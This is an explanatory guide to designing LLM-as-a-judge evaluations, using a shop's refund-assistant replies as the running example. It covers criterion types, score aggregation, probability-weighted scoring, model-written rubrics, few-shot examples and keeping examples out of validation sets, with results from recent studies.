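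Separate criteria are still easier to act on. If 12% of replies fail, an overall verdict doesn't show whether the assistant gets the deadline wrong or forgets the sale-item rule. Rao and Callison-Burch used the failed criteria as feedback to revise the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that reviewed ten scientific papers. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the reviews, one revision raised the model's average score from 0.47 to 0.85, about the same as with expert-written instructions (0.82). When GPT-5.4-mini judged new reviews, the gain was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74. Both judges used the rubric that had guided the revision, so the gain may not carry over to qualities the rubric left out.

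Judges also tell good answers from bad ones more accurately when the criteria fit the question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on medical answers with judges from the Qwen family. The judges were more accurate with criteria that physicians had written for the particular question than with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Good and bad answers often both met the general criteria, which produced ties. The shop will probably need different criteria for refund questions and delivery questions.

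### Yes/no, ordered and categorical criteria

Each criterion also needs a set of possible verdicts. A yes/no criterion suits a clear requirement, such as the deadline. An ordered criterion, with levels from worst to best, suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how easy a reply is to follow. A categorical criterion has unordered options. For example, the judge could report whether a reply offers money back, store credit, an exchange or nothing, and a program could compare this with what the customer is entitled to.

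Rao and Callison-Burch tested all three types in early 2026 on CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge.

| Criterion | Type | Same label as the reference | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes/no | 87% | Cohen's kappa 0.64 |
| Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity | Ordered | 38–58% | 85–93% within one step |
| Response length | Categorical | 81% | Found 70% of the too-short answers and 14% of the too-long ones |

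On the ordered criteria, the judge was usually close to the reference label, but it chose the ends of the scale too often and was somewhat generous overall. Being within one step of the label may be enough if the shop only needs to know roughly how clear its replies are, but not if it uses a cut-off score to decide which replies to send.

These results don't establish that yes/no criteria are more reliable. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion in the set, so the 87% may reflect the subject as much as the format. A random guess is also right half the time with two options, but only a fifth of the time with five. The figures don't measure agreement with people, because a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. A second round of annotation on 50 conversations agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.69.

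Another of their experiments suggests that how often judges disagree depends on the subject of the criteria, even when the format stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash applied the same yes/no criteria to long research reports, they disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

Recent judges do well on many individual yes/no checks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a balanced accuracy of about 91% on criteria for research reports and 89% on criteria for coding tasks, measured against human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so a judge that always outputs "Yes" gets 50%. Judges do worse on some checks that look simple. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o was right only 61% of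 the time about whether items appeared in the required order, and all the judges examined had trouble with format. Ordinary code can check a word limit, a required link or the order of a list more reliably and with almost no compute.

A scale with a pass mark adds another difficulty, because models differ in how readily they give the top score. Asgari and colleagues had three models score the same security reports from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56% and Opus 5.5 passed 79%. When the models used the six hand-written yes/no checks instead, each passed at least 96%. A team that uses a pass mark has to set it using human-labelled replies, and set it again whenever it changes the judge model.

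### Combining the verdicts

Autorubric combines separate verdicts into a score with the formula

score = clip(Σ *vᵢwᵢ* / *W*₊)

where *vᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *wᵢ* is the weight of the criterion, and *W*₊ is the sum of the positive weights. For ordered and categorical criteria, *vᵢ* is a value between 0 and 1 that the author assigns to each option. Faults have negative weights. "Clip" means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. If a rubric contains only faults, the score starts at 1 and falls by the share of the total penalty weight that the reply incurs.

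The shop's earlier weights were 3 for the correct deadline, 1 for the sale-item rule and −2 for a false promise, so *W*₊ is 4.

| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline, no sale-item rule, no false promise | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| The same reply with a false promise | (3 − 2) / 4 | 0.25 |
| Only a false promise | −2 / 4, raised to 0 | 0 |
| Correct deadline, sale-item rule impossible to assess, no false promise | 3 / 3 | 1 |

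The reinforcement learning formula in the first section gave the reply in the top row 0.83 because the formula also awards points for avoiding a fault. An empty reply would score 2 / 6, or 0.33, under that formula and 0 under Autorubric's.

The last row shows what happens when the judge answers "Cannot assess" and the framework skips the criterion, which also removes its weight from *W*₊. Autorubric has other settings that keep the criterion, and counting it as 0 would give 3 / 4, or 0.75. Skipping is fair when the order record is missing, but it can raise the score of a reply about which little is known. The instructions should therefore reserve "Cannot assess" for missing reference material, so that a reply that omits the deadline fails the criterion.

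In any weighted average, good points can compensate for serious errors. If the shop added six minor criteria with a weight of 1 each, a reply with the wrong deadline could still score 0.70. Requiring a reply to pass every criterion can be far too strict. For one set of model-written checks, Asgari and colleagues found that only 5.6% of correct reports passed all of them, but 69.4% failed at most one. The shop could require a correct deadline and no false promises, and use the weighted score only to compare replies that meet both conditions.

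### From the model's output to a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then selecting one. A verdict written first therefore cannot depend on the explanation that follows it. If the judge writes the explanation first, it can find the delivery date and count the days before it gives a verdict.

Extra reasoning doesn't always improve the verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence as mixed and treat it as a setting to test. They also caution that an explanation may justify the verdict after the fact, so a convincing one doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

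For ordered criteria, the probabilities can supply a finer score. G-Eval, the 2023 method from Microsoft, multiplies each possible score by the probability of its token and adds up the results:

score = Σ *s* · *p*(*s*)

Suppose the judge rates the clarity of two replies from 1 to 5.

| | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
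| Reply A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

For reply B, the sum is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.35. A judge that outputs only its most likely score would give both replies a 4, but their weighted scores differ.

In practice, some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as a line break. If 10% went to such tokens for reply B and the five scores kept their relative probabilities, the weighted sum would fall from 4.35 to 3.92. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the five scores restores 4.35. Weighting works best when the judge gives the score straight after the prompt. If it first writes an explanation that ends "so the reply deserves a 4", nearly all the probability will probably be on 4, and weighting will barely change the score.

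Some providers don't release token probabilities, in which case the shop can ask for the score several times at a temperature above 0 and average the results. With 20 samples, the average for reply A would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish it from reply B but not from a reply scoring 3.80.

Repeating a yes/no or categorical verdict and taking the majority is less obviously worth the extra runs. On CHARM-100, majority votes over three or five runs raised Gemini-3-Flash's exact accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each configuration once, so differences of this size could be noise.

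### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge may score reply A above reply B when it grades them separately, but pick B when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on about 10,800 pairs of replies to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. On a 5-point scale, the scores contradicted the comparison for 28% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 23% with Llama-3.1-70B.

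The contradictions in these figures include pairs that the judge scored equally but for which it preferred one answer in the comparison. For example, replies A and B from the table above would count as a contradiction if the judge scored both 4 and then preferred B. Some contradictions therefore arise because a 5-point scale has too few levels to express the judge's preference.

TrustJudge uses a 100-point scale and probability weighting with the correction for other tokens, which reduced contradictions to 23% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the gain came from the weighting itself, since G-Eval-style scoring already reduced contradictions to 23% and 16%. Fewer contradictions didn't always mean more accurate scores. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked score than the plain score was about half the time (45% to 57% of cases, depending on the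 judge).

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. It might also call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. With GPT-4o as the judge, 24% of groups of five answers contained at least one such contradiction, and most of the contradictions involved ties.

Many of those ties arose because Wang and colleagues' baseline ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two results differed. TrustJudge instead adds each verdict's probabilities from the two orders and chooses the verdict with the highest total. Suppose the probabilities for "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 in one order, and 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55 in the other. The baseline records a tie because the two orders favor different answers. The totals are 1.00, 0.15 and 0.85, so TrustJudge chooses A. Adding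 the probabilities reduced the share of contradictory groups for GPT-4o from 24% to 6%.

All but one of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a small reasoning model that gave contradictory verdicts on 59% of pairs, compared with 30% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The rates for current models may be quite different, but the shop can measure its own judge's rate by having it score a few hundred replies and then compare them in pairs.

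### Information that the score leaves out

Probability weighting recovers some information from the model's last step. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) examines a model's earlier activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In the study, two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

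Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before each score. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large number of separate features, to find the few dozen features that differed between summaries experts had rated high and low. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert rating from those features, and tested it on 320 summaries it had not been trained on.

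The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion, although the two margins for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. When Gemma 3 judged coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for the probe and 0.50 for the judge's own score. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where alpha was 0.56 for the probe and 0.64 for the judge's own score.

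The probe had an advantage because it learned from expert ratings and the judges had seen none. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' scores, those scores improved but still did worse than the probe. The results are correlations, so they don't establish that a judge uses these features when scoring.

The largest gap was for fluency, where Gemma 3's scores had an alpha of −0.42 with the experts, worse than chance, and the probe reached 0.56. The wording of the criterion may partly explain Gemma 3's result. The description ruled out formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judge may have penalised nearly every summary for something the experts ignored. A shop that uses a commercial model can't inspect its activations, but it can look for this kind of error by reading the model's explanations for verdicts that differ from the staff's labels.

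### Who should write the criteria, and when

The refund staff should write the criteria, or at least approve every one, because they know which omissions cause trouble. They will probably need several attempts. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues watched eight practitioners set up a judge for news headlines. The participants found it hard to express what they wanted in words a model could follow, and sometimes hard to decide what made a headline good. One struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing any headlines.

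*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital chatbot and asked them to write criteria. The participants found it easier to recognise a bad reply than to explain what was wrong with it. They also wanted different things from the replies. For example, one thought sympathetic remarks wasted the patient's time, while two others counted them as empathy.

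Many people changed their criteria as they read the outputs. This is usually called criteria drift, and Asgari and colleagues trace the observation to EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues presented in 2024. For example, a staff member may begin with a rule that every reply must state the deadline, then decide that it shouldn't apply to a customer who only asked where to post the parcel. EvalGen aligns the automatic checks with the grades people give. MetricMate builds on the same idea. Its users sort outputs into good and bad groups, and the tool proposes criteria that might explain the difference. It then divides a broad criterion such as "friendliness" into narrower checks such as "uses a greeting", with examples that pass and fail each one.

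If the standard drifts during labeling, the early labels follow the old standard, and a judge that correctly applies the new one will appear to be wrong. The staff should relabel the early replies once the criteria stop changing. They also need to revise the criteria without using the validation set, since criteria written to fit a particular set will look better on that set than they are.

When a reply must pass several criteria, Asgari and colleagues have a simple method to find the ones that need revision. For each reply that fails, they divide one point equally among the criteria it failed. Points from bad replies count as credit, and points from good replies count as blame. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly fails four good replies. Three fail only the criterion that requires a reminder about unworn items, and the fourth fails both that criterion and the deadline criterion. The reminder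 criterion gets 3.5 points of blame and the deadline criterion gets 0.5. If every bad reply that fails the reminder criterion also fails another criterion, the shop can delete the reminder criterion without letting more bad replies through.

### Criteria written by models

Having a model write the criteria saves expert time, but the model may then judge less accurately than it would with no criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 55.6% of pairs without criteria, but in only 42.9% when it first wrote a rubric from the question alone and then applied it. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. Both models did worse with rubrics than the 50% expected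 from random guessing. Ties could explain part of this if they were counted as errors, since two answers can easily satisfy the same number of criteria.

GPT-4o did much better when it was given eight sample answers before writing the rubric, with an accuracy of 66.8% on JudgeBench. On a second set, of people's preferences between chatbots, its accuracy was 64.7%, still slightly below the 67.1% it reached with no rubric. Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics automatically. They split up any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfied, because it hardly separates good answers from bad ones. They removed duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and reduced the weight of criteria that tended to give the same verdict as each other. The refined rubrics reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the preference data.

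Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have shown the same weakness. In *RubricBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 was right 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with one it had written itself, and 82.9% with one written by people. The judge mainly lacked a good description of what to look for. Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at around 85%, because judges still made errors in applying the criteria, which a later section examines.

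Dhole and Agichtein tested model-written rubrics on 300 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote rubrics in six ways, and a smaller one, Qwen3-4B, scored the same human-written answers with those rubrics and with the physicians'. The Spearman correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.55. Rubrics written from the question alone gave 0.43. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions worked best, at 0.55. For the shop, this would mean giving the model the staff's criteria for refunds when it drafts criteria for exchanges.

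The average score also fell from 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics to −0.04 with rubrics written from the question alone. One of Dhole and Agichtein's examples suggests a possible reason. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post, the model wrote the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and gave it −5 points. A safe answer meets this criterion as worded, so it loses five points. A criterion with a negative weight has to describe the fault, such as "Suggests managing complications at home". A person can easily spot this kind of mistake, which is easy to make in a long rubric.

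A model's suggestions can still save time if experts choose among them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to propose criteria for four legal and business reviews. Experts had already written 58 to 73 criteria for each. The full pool of suggestions covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but the top 60 in an automatic ranking covered only 34.9%. The same model judged which criteria matched, without a human check, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that the model proposed most of the important criteria but the automatic ranking failed to select many of them.

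Models may also write criteria that require things nobody asked for. In the security experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve checks for each simulated system, and only 4% of the correct reports passed all of them. Nearly every check that a correct report failed required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

Asking a model to review an existing rubric caused similar damage. After Opus revised the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another case, Opus deleted as "vague" a check for any other real weakness that a report had left out, which had been added because of human labels. The judge then caught only 8% to 25% of such omissions, down from 100%. Of 186 checks that models deleted during these reviews, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever contributed to failing a good output.

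Asgari and colleagues prevented most of this by treating a rubric like computer code. They accepted a revision only if it did not make the rubric perform worse on labelled outputs, and they protected the checks that came from human labels. Nine of ten series of revisions that would otherwise have gone wrong stayed within five points of their starting quality on systems that had not been used for these decisions.

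## Adding graded examples to the prompt

Even a carefully worded criterion leaves some replies undecided. Under the shop's criterion, a reply passes if it says the customer has 30 days from delivery or gives the date those days end, and fails if it gives a different number of days. Suppose a jacket arrived on 9 March, and on 3 April the assistant writes that the customer has five days left. The reply is correct, because the 30 days end on 8 April, but five is also "a different number of days". Another reply says the customer has "a month from delivery". Many people would treat that as 30 days, but the month ends on 9 April, one day too late.

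The refund staff can put both replies into the prompt as graded examples, with the verdicts they want:

```
GRADED EXAMPLES

Case: Jacket delivered on 9 March. On 3 April the customer
asks whether it is too late to return it.
Reply: You're still in time. You have five days left,
counting from today.
Output: "Five days left" from 3 April gives 8 April, which
is 30 days after delivery.
Yes

Case: Jacket delivered on 9 March. On 12 March the customer
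asks how long she has to return it.
Reply: There's no rush. You have a month from delivery to
send it back.
Output: "A month from delivery" gives 9 April, one day after
the 30 days end.
No
```

The first example shows that a correct countdown passes, even if the reply mentions neither the 30 days nor the date. The second shows that a near-equivalent fails if it leads to the wrong last day. Both follow the output format the prompt requires, so the judge also sees what a finished verdict looks like.

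Here the staff could get a similar result by adding one sentence to the criterion, such as "Pass any wording that leads to the correct last day." That rule is shorter than two examples and covers more cases. Examples are more useful when the staff can recognise a bad reply but struggle to explain why it is bad. For instance, a reply might hedge so much ("you should be fine until about 8 April") that it hardly states a deadline.

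### What a judge can learn from examples

Examples can show what the numbers on a rating scale mean. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha between the models and human raters was 0.910 with a bare instruction, 0.916 with a fuller instruction and three examples, and 0.941 with a long prompt that contained more examples, a description of each score and a reasoning procedure.

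Most of that improvement came from one of the four scales, which ran from −3 to 3. With short prompts, the judges' toxicity ratings on this scale were too high, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. The longer prompts reduced this misunderstanding. When the same models rated whether sentences were positive or negative, alpha was about 0.96 with every prompt, so there was little room for examples to improve agreement.

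Examples may also make a judge stricter. In a second task, the ten models decided whether answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were correct, with the right answer in the prompt. Wrong answers that the models accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the bare instruction and 52.4% with the longest prompt, although accuracy barely changed. A judge that makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts, which was about the average, would go from roughly 17 false passes and 4 false fails to 11 and 10. This is an improvement only if false passes do more harm than false fails. In both tasks the instructions grew along with the examples, so the effect of the examples can't be separated out from these figures.

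Some judges give nearly every answer a similar score, and examples can widen the range they use. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had three open models score health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges' scores varied about a third as much as the human scores without examples and 62% as much with them. But the judges didn't become much better at telling good advice from bad. Their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.122, which is still close to zero.

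### What examples can teach by mistake

A judge can also draw unintended conclusions from the examples. If four out of five examples fail, it may lean toward failing new replies. At the shop, random selection would probably cause the opposite problem. When 5% of replies are wrong, five random examples include no wrong reply 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, balances the verdicts among its examples to keep the judge from inferring how common each one is. An even split doesn't match the shop's real failure rate either, but it favors neither verdict.

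The judge may also fail a correct reply because it shares a surface feature with the failing examples. Given the second example above, it could fail any reply containing the word "month". But for a jacket delivered on 9 April, a month and 30 days both end on 9 May, so the staff would pass the reply. Similarly, if both failing examples are short, the judge may fail a short correct reply.

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) suggests that the choice of examples can change how readily a model counts text as relevant. In this study of document search, models highlighted the parts of Wikipedia articles that answered a query, after seeing six example articles with the relevant text marked. One set of examples used very short articles and another used longer ones. In one of the two test collections, GPT-4.1-mini found 75% of the text that people had marked when it was given the short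 examples, and 61% of what it highlighted was relevant. With the longer examples it found 84%, but only 53% of what it highlighted was relevant. The two sets contained different articles, so length may not be the only reason for the change.

A single example with a numerical score can pull the judge's other scores towards it. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried to use this effect to make scores steadier. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10, and was counted as correct only if it gave the best answer a higher score than the other three. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% when the prompt included a good answer to another question with its score, and 73.8% when it included a bad one. An example from an unrelated subject worked as well as a good one from the same subject. This suggests the judge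 learned more about the scale than about the subject, although differences this small are within the margin of error.

### Early tests, from 2023 and 2024

Several early experiments measured whether examples made a judge more consistent, which doesn't require human ratings. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried few-shot prompts as a remedy for position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge is consistent in this sense if it chooses the same answer after the two answers swap places. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiment and says the examples improved consistency. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as with repeated runs.

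The same limit applies to *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the largest early test of many examples. In it, GPT-4o graded another model's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half the ratings changed between two runs. The ratings became steadily more consistent as the number of examples rose to 128, but consistency hardly changed when the added questions and answers had no grades.

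A language model graded these examples, so they could make GPT-4o's grading more consistent but couldn't bring it closer to a human standard. To check quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its own explanations written with and without examples, and it judged the ones written with examples to be better. No human ratings confirmed that judgment.

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Llama grade school essays, with and without examples. Both models generally graded more harshly than the human raters, and their scores correlated poorly with the raters' scores. A newer version, Llama 3, did better.

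Part of the gap arose because the human graders tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes, even though the rubrics covered them. The models gave lower scores for those mistakes. Graded essays in a prompt therefore reflect the raters' habits as well as the rubric, and the two may conflict. If the refund staff sometimes pass a friendly reply with a vague deadline, they should correct those labels before using the replies as examples.

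### Results with newer judges

Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge of students' answers to four university chemistry questions. The answers averaged about 120 words, and human graders had marked each one against six to eight yes/no criteria. The model applied the same criteria, first without examples and then with five examples whose verdicts were balanced. Its accuracy against the human grades rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions.

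Adding the examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 22. Rao and Callison-Burch don't treat this as proof of a general effect, because several decisions concern the same student's answer and are not independent. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on the graded answers reached 86.8%, so five examples in a prompt were a poor substitute for training when about a thousand graded answers were available.

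The same researchers also tested the effect of removing examples from a judge prompt. The test used 80 of the artificial conversations in CHARM-100 and all six criteria, for a total of 480 verdicts. The standard prompt included three examples.

| Judge | Accuracy with examples | Change after removing them | Approximate number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | −0.6 points | 3 fewer correct |
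| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | −2.7 points | 13 fewer correct |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.4% | +2.1 points | 10 more correct |

Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of three verdicts means very little. Even with examples, LLaMA agreed with the reference labels no more often than chance, so its improvement is also hard to interpret. The results don't support the idea that examples reliably help, but they are too weak to show that examples hurt small models.

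Examples had larger and less predictable effects on legal judgements. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) covers ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two computer programs and one legal expert each picked out passages meant to explain that outcome. A second expert then decided whether each set of passages supported the outcome and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three language models from 2023 and 2024 made the same decisions, either without examples or with four of the second expert's assessments from cases about the same right. The examples included the expert's brief comments, either as written or polished. The table gives each model's agreement with the second expert, measured by Cohen's kappa.

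| Question and judge | No examples | Examples with brief comments | Examples with polished comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: Gemma-2-27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sufficient: Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Sufficient: Mixtral-8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Supportive: Gemma-2-27B | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Supportive: Llama-3.1-70B | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Supportive: Mixtral-8×7B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

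The examples brought Gemma from below chance to slight agreement but made Llama, the best judge without examples, worse on both questions. These estimates are very uncertain, however, because they come from only 30 sets of passages. The 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.71 for Llama's 0.40 and 0.00 to 0.60 for its 0.30.

Base rates may have contributed. On both questions, the expert had rejected nine of ten sets from one program and seven of ten from the other. Examples from those sets would mostly be failures, which could easily have led a judge to treat failure as the normal verdict.

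A judge can do well on replies similar to its examples and still fail on new material. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) built a judge for qualities of short stories such as authenticity and empathy. The study took 97 stories with human ratings, set aside a fifth as possible examples and tested the judge on the rest. The best single judge, Llama 3.1 70B with seven examples, reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.606 with the human ratings. An earlier study reached about 0.51 using GPT-4o without examples. Because the models also differed, the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone.

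The researchers then combined the best configuration for each quality, which raised the correlation to 0.644, and used the result to judge 60 pairs of new stories by stronger models. In each pair, one story came from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The judge scored that story higher in 98.3% of pairs, while seven human readers gave it only 55.2% of their votes. The readers disagreed so much (alpha 0.070) that the judge had hardly any common standard to match, but its near-unanimous verdicts did not reflect that disagreement. The original stories had differed more clearly in quality. The shop could have the same problem if its examples and test replies all came from an old version of the assistant whose mistakes were easier to spot.

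### How to choose the examples

The studies above used between one and 128 examples, and none established a best number. The story judge was tried with five, seven and ten. Saha and colleagues chose six because of limited space in the prompt. They also cite an earlier comparison of seven ways to select examples for judging search results. It recommended using many examples and taking them from the same query as the document being judged, but it tested one small model. For the shop, the equivalent would be to use deadline examples for deadline questions and separate ones for sale items.

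Random selection is simple, but a small random set can easily miss an important kind of reply. The story study instead clustered the rated stories by their scores on five qualities and took representative stories from the clusters, so the examples covered different patterns of strength and weakness. The shop could choose varied examples by hand, with one reply that omits the starting point, one that gives the wrong number of days, and two or three that state the deadline correctly in different words.

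A third method is to search the graded examples for those worded most like each new reply. The prompt then includes cases close to the one being judged, but replies with similar wording can deserve different verdicts. If the return window is 30 days, "You can return it within 30 days of delivery" is correct and "You can return it within 60 days of delivery" is wrong, though only the number differs. A judge given three correct replies with nearly the same sentence might miss the wrong number. The prompt also changes from one reply to the next, which makes it harder to work out why two replies received different verdicts.

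In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on hate speech, offensive language and abuse, using four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They chose examples by similarity, by how much human raters had disagreed about them, or by both. Early trials suggested that the first two methods could produce examples that were too alike or too varied to be useful. The choice of examples noticeably affected the results, but few-shot prompts often failed to reproduce the range of human opinions. An example with a single label doesn't show whether raters disagreed about it, so contested replies need the "Could be either" label if the shop uses one.

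Vaugrante and Hagendorff avoided contested cases and picked sentences on which the human raters agreed and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale. Clear examples like these show what a 2 or a 6 looks like, while borderline examples, such as the two refund replies, show where a pass becomes a fail. Which kind the shop needs depends on the mistakes its judge makes. If the judge already grades obvious cases correctly, adding more of them will only lengthen the prompt.

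The order of the examples can also matter, although the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues describe judges as sensitive to order, while Muscato and colleagues found little difference between a random order and one that moved from cases raters agreed on to cases they disputed. A team can check its own judge by reversing the examples and counting how many verdicts change.

It is also unclear whether examples should include reasons. In the human-rights study, polishing the expert's comments never helped noticeably and usually lowered agreement slightly, so the refund staff needn't rewrite their notes. But the experiment had no examples with verdicts alone, so it doesn't show whether the comments themselves were useful. Song and colleagues compared graded examples that included reasons with answers that had neither a grade nor a reason, so their results don't separate the effect of reasons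 from that of grades either. Including reasons does have a practical advantage at the shop, because the judge must write an explanation before its verdict and an example without one would contradict that instruction.

Even carefully chosen examples may not transfer the standard of the people who graded them. *Jury Duty* (2026) showed six image-judging models examples rated by people in the United States or in mainland China. The models' scores barely depended on which group's ratings they saw. On Chinese images, the share of low scores (1 or 2) stayed between 10.9% and 12.7% in all four combinations of raters and example images, and the models' scores still differed from the human ratings. A shop that wants its judge to apply the refund staff's standard can't assume that a few examples graded by the staff will be enough.

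### Why examples must stay out of the validation set

A reply that serves as an example can't also be used to test the judge, because the prompt already contains its correct verdict. In the table of 100 replies from earlier, the judge caught 8 of 20 bad ones, or 40%. Suppose the staff put five of those 20 in the prompt and ran the test again on all 100. The judge would copy the five verdicts. If it still caught 40% of the other 15, it would appear to catch 11 of 20, or 55%, without being any better at judging new replies.

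Near-copies cause the same problem. If the assistant often reuses a sentence, the staff should keep all replies with that sentence on the same side of the split. They should also split the labelled replies before choosing examples, because someone who looks through the whole collection will be tempted to pick the cases the judge got wrong in the last test.

Trying many prompts on the validation set leaks information more slowly. If the shop tests ten sets of examples and keeps the one with the highest agreement, part of that set's advantage will be luck. The story judge's correlation of 0.644 has this weakness because the researchers chose the best configuration for each quality on the same stories they used to calculate the correlation. A safer arrangement uses a pool of possible examples, a development set for comparing prompts, and a validation set that stays untouched until the end. Rao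 and Callison-Burch did this in the chemistry test, using a standard split of 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test.

A team with very few labelled items can make full use of them by having each serve as an example in some prompts and a test case in another. Namazov and colleagues did this by judging each set of passages with a prompt that included the expert's assessments of four other sets, so no item was an example and a test case in the same prompt. This tests the method of choosing examples, so the final prompt with its fixed examples would still need its own test.

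### When examples are worth their cost

Each example makes the prompt longer. In the maths study, a prompt with 128 examples was about 70 times as long as a prompt with one. Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of each request. This discount helps with a fixed set of examples, but not with examples that a search selects for each reply. For the shop, getting enough labelled replies may be a bigger problem than the price of longer prompts, because wrong replies are rare and any that go into the prompt are no longer available for testing.

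Lail and Markham compared adding graded examples with cheaper alternatives, which few studies have done. The figures below are for GPT-5.4, and costs are relative to scoring each answer once with the plain prompt.

| Change to the judge | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 1 |
| One scored example | 72.4–73.8% | Slightly more |
| One sentence stating the criterion | 74.7% | Almost the same |
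| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5 |
| Average of eight scores, with a low-scoring example | 81.7% | More than 5 |
| Average of eight scores, with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

The example added almost nothing once the judge averaged eight scores. It had probably helped by reducing random variation, which averaging removes more thoroughly. The criterion still added 2.1 points because it specified what the judge should look for. GPT-5.4 had supplied the example's score itself, so this test, like the one by Song and colleagues, can't show what a judge might gain from an example graded by a human.

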